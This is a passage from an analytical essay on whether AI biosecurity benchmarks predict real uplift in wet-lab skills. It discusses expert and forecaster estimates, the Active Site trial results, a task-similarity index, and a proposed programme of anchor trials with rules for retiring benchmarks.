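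Multiplication can turn modest changes into a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5% succeed and that each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million. If AI brings in two more groups, lets each make 25 attempts and raises the success rate to 7%, the damage becomes

12 × 25 × 0.07 × $1 million = $21 million

The model is useful because it shows how separate effects combine into a doubling that no single benchmark result would suggest. It also multiplies disagreements. Groups A and B differed by a factor of about 1.8 on one step. If the same gap held on each of four steps, their totals would differ by a factor of 1.8⁴, or more than ten.

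Nine human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed the other eight by playing five invented experts. It also assessed the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's. In two scenarios, the risk model implied that current AI reduces the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's ranges being narrower than the baseline's.

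They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and acknowledge that there is "no objectively verifiable data" linking a benchmark score to uplift in any of the quantities. The width of the final distribution reflects the experts' uncertainty and disagreement, but it can't show how far they all are from the truth. Measuring that requires comparing their estimates with an actual result.

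### Forecasts checked against a trial

The Forecasting Research Institute made such a comparison with the Active Site trial by asking 77 people to predict the results before they were known (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The table gives their median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

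| | Internet only | With models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. All three medians were too high, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. There were only 17 virologists, so that ranking is uncertain, but it should worry anyone who relies on specialists to turn scores into probabilities. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with a model, since four completions among 77 people are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%. They may have been right about the ratio of success with a model to success without one, because their medians implied roughly a doubling, which the trial was too small to exclude.

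The institute also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

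They then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. Given this fivefold uplift, their median probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If that increase is right, it means at least 400 more expected deaths in the year, since the forecast covers outbreaks that kill 100,000 people or more (0.004 × 100,000). Of the available evidence, these forecasts come closest to showing how much a given uplift raises risk.

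This link between score and risk is shaky. The definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The forecasters may also have taken a fivefold uplift as a sign that AI had become more capable in general, in which case some of the added risk doesn't come from novices with better laboratory skills. The biggest problem is that one year, with or without an outbreak, can't show whether a forecast of 0.7% was right. Agreement among the forecasters doesn't show that either, even though their estimates moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's answers.

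Forecasts of the next trial can be checked against its results. The median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, up from four, so a repeat of the same size would barely test the 2026 forecast, though a result of 25% would refute it. Researchers could use the accuracy of such forecasts to decide whose judgement to give more weight when a risk model includes numbers that no trial can provide.

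### How closely a safe task must resemble the dangerous one

Even a benchmark that perfectly predicted uplift in trials on harmless tasks would not show whether that uplift carries over to dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar the two kinds of task are. In their example, experts describe each task with 18 numbers covering the thinking it demands, the subjects it draws on, the resources it needs and the risks it involves, and a formula combines the numbers for two tasks into a similarity index. Researchers would then measure uplift on both tasks in a set of pairs to learn how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

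The safe task would have to predict uplift on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, in data not used to fit the prediction, before anyone extended a result to a dangerous task. The paper's appendix sets a lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. The table compares both with IQWiG's cutoffs. Its last two columns show how much the predictor reduces the typical error in estimating uplift, and how often the higher-scoring of two models gives more uplift. Both columns assume that scores and uplift follow bell curves.

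| Bar | Correlation | R² | Reduction in error | Higher scorer gives more uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, appendix | 0.25 | 0.06 | 3% | 58% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, main text | 0.50 | 0.25 | 13% | 67% |
| IQWiG, rejected at or below | 0.70 | 0.49 | 29% | 75% |
| IQWiG, accepted at or above | 0.85 | 0.72 | 47% | 82% |

An R² of 0.25 is too low to justify clearing a model. A developer who used such a predictor to choose the safer of two models would be wrong a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin flip. Kemp and Prasad describe a breast cancer surrogate with an R² of 0.24 across 12 trials as showing little association with survival, and consider it a failed surrogate. A threshold of 0.25 might be good enough for deciding which benchmarks deserve further study, and it could also justify extra caution about a model with a high score.

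Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their index needs more work. In their worked example, making a harmless protein has an 88% chance of being a valid stand-in for planning to acquire dangerous materials. But with the illustrative values they chose, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. Doubling all the weights in the printed formula also halves the similarity, when it should have no effect.

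A more fundamental problem is that the method requires measuring uplift on the target task, and nobody can do that for a real weapon. Researchers can test the index only on pairs of safe tasks and then have to extrapolate to dangerous ones. In the worked example, the two tasks differ most on the risk dimensions, such as how far the harm could spread. This will often be the case, since substitute tasks are safe because they lack those features. The index is still worth developing, because evaluators who used it would have to state how far they were extrapolating and in which direction.

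### A validation programme

A programme that met these objections would begin by using the same laboratory tasks, recruitment rules and scoring in every trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, which would also show which stage a benchmark predicts. In a small existing example of a shared task, Reflection, the company behind the model Beam, had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives mean scores of 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, on a rubric that covers 14 parts of the plan. Nobody carried out the plans, but the difference in scores can't come from a difference between the tasks.

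Each trial would then include several models with clearly different scores. Four models spaced evenly between, say, 20% and 65% on VCT are much more informative than two neighbours. Suppose that success at a task such as cell culture rises by 5 percentage points from each model to the next, from 55% to 70%. Comparing two neighbouring models would take about 1,500 people per group. Testing for a trend across all four takes

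n ≈ 7.85 × p(1 − p) / (5d²) ≈ 150

people per group, where p is the average success rate (0.625) and d is the step between models (0.05). With an internet-only group, that makes 750 people. At the Active Site trial's average cost per participant, one such trial would cost about $9 million, though probably less in practice because many of the costs are fixed.

One trial should also compare a model before and after unlearning, with everything else the same. Like CAST, it would test whether changing the surrogate changes the outcome. If the WMDP score falls by 30 points and participants do just as well with the unlearned model, developers should stop citing low scores after unlearning as evidence of safety, even if WMDP predicts uplift well across ordinary models.

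The benchmark's maintainers would register their predictions before each trial starts, giving an expected uplift and a 90% interval for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep such registrations in secure storage, since the details could help an attacker. The maintainers would also have to fix any cutoff before the trial starts because, as Kemp and Prasad note, researchers who try many cutoffs for a surrogate will eventually find one that works by chance. As in cybersecurity, the predictions should also be more accurate than a simple forecast, such as one that uses only each model's release date.

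Anchor trials would repeat this about once a year, and benchmarks would cover the models released in between. One downloadable model should appear in every trial, since nobody can alter or withdraw it. If its uplift changes between trials, the participants or the laboratory have changed. Five trials with four models each would give 20 data points, though models in the same trial share a comparison group, so their results aren't fully independent. Even then, the observed correlation would have to reach about 0.94 to meet IQWiG's standard. It seems unreasonable to ignore benchmarks until that happens. Kemp and Prasad accept unvalidated surrogates for rare and dire conditions with few treatments, provided that a trial of the real outcome has already recruited all its patients. Under a similar rule, a developer could use an unvalidated benchmark to justify adding precautions at any time, but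 could use one to justify removing them only while an anchor trial was under way.

Drug approvals show why rules for retiring a surrogate have to be set in advance. Of 36 cancer drugs that US regulators approved on the basis of surrogates between 2004 and 2008, 17 later showed no clear benefit in survival or quality of life, and only one of those 17 lost its authorisation. One rule could be to retire a benchmark when three or more of the eight predictions from two successive trials fall outside their 90% intervals. If the errors are independent, this would happen about 4% of the time when the intervals really cover 90% of results, and 68% of the time when they cover only 60%.

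A second, stricter rule should apply when a trial confirms a large uplift from a model that the benchmark had cleared. Developers should then immediately stop using the benchmark to clear models, even if this is its first miss. A third rule would retire a benchmark when the leading models' scores no longer differ by more than the noise. Developers would need to run the old benchmark and its replacement on the same models for at least one anchor trial, because validating the old benchmark doesn't validate a harder test on the same subject.
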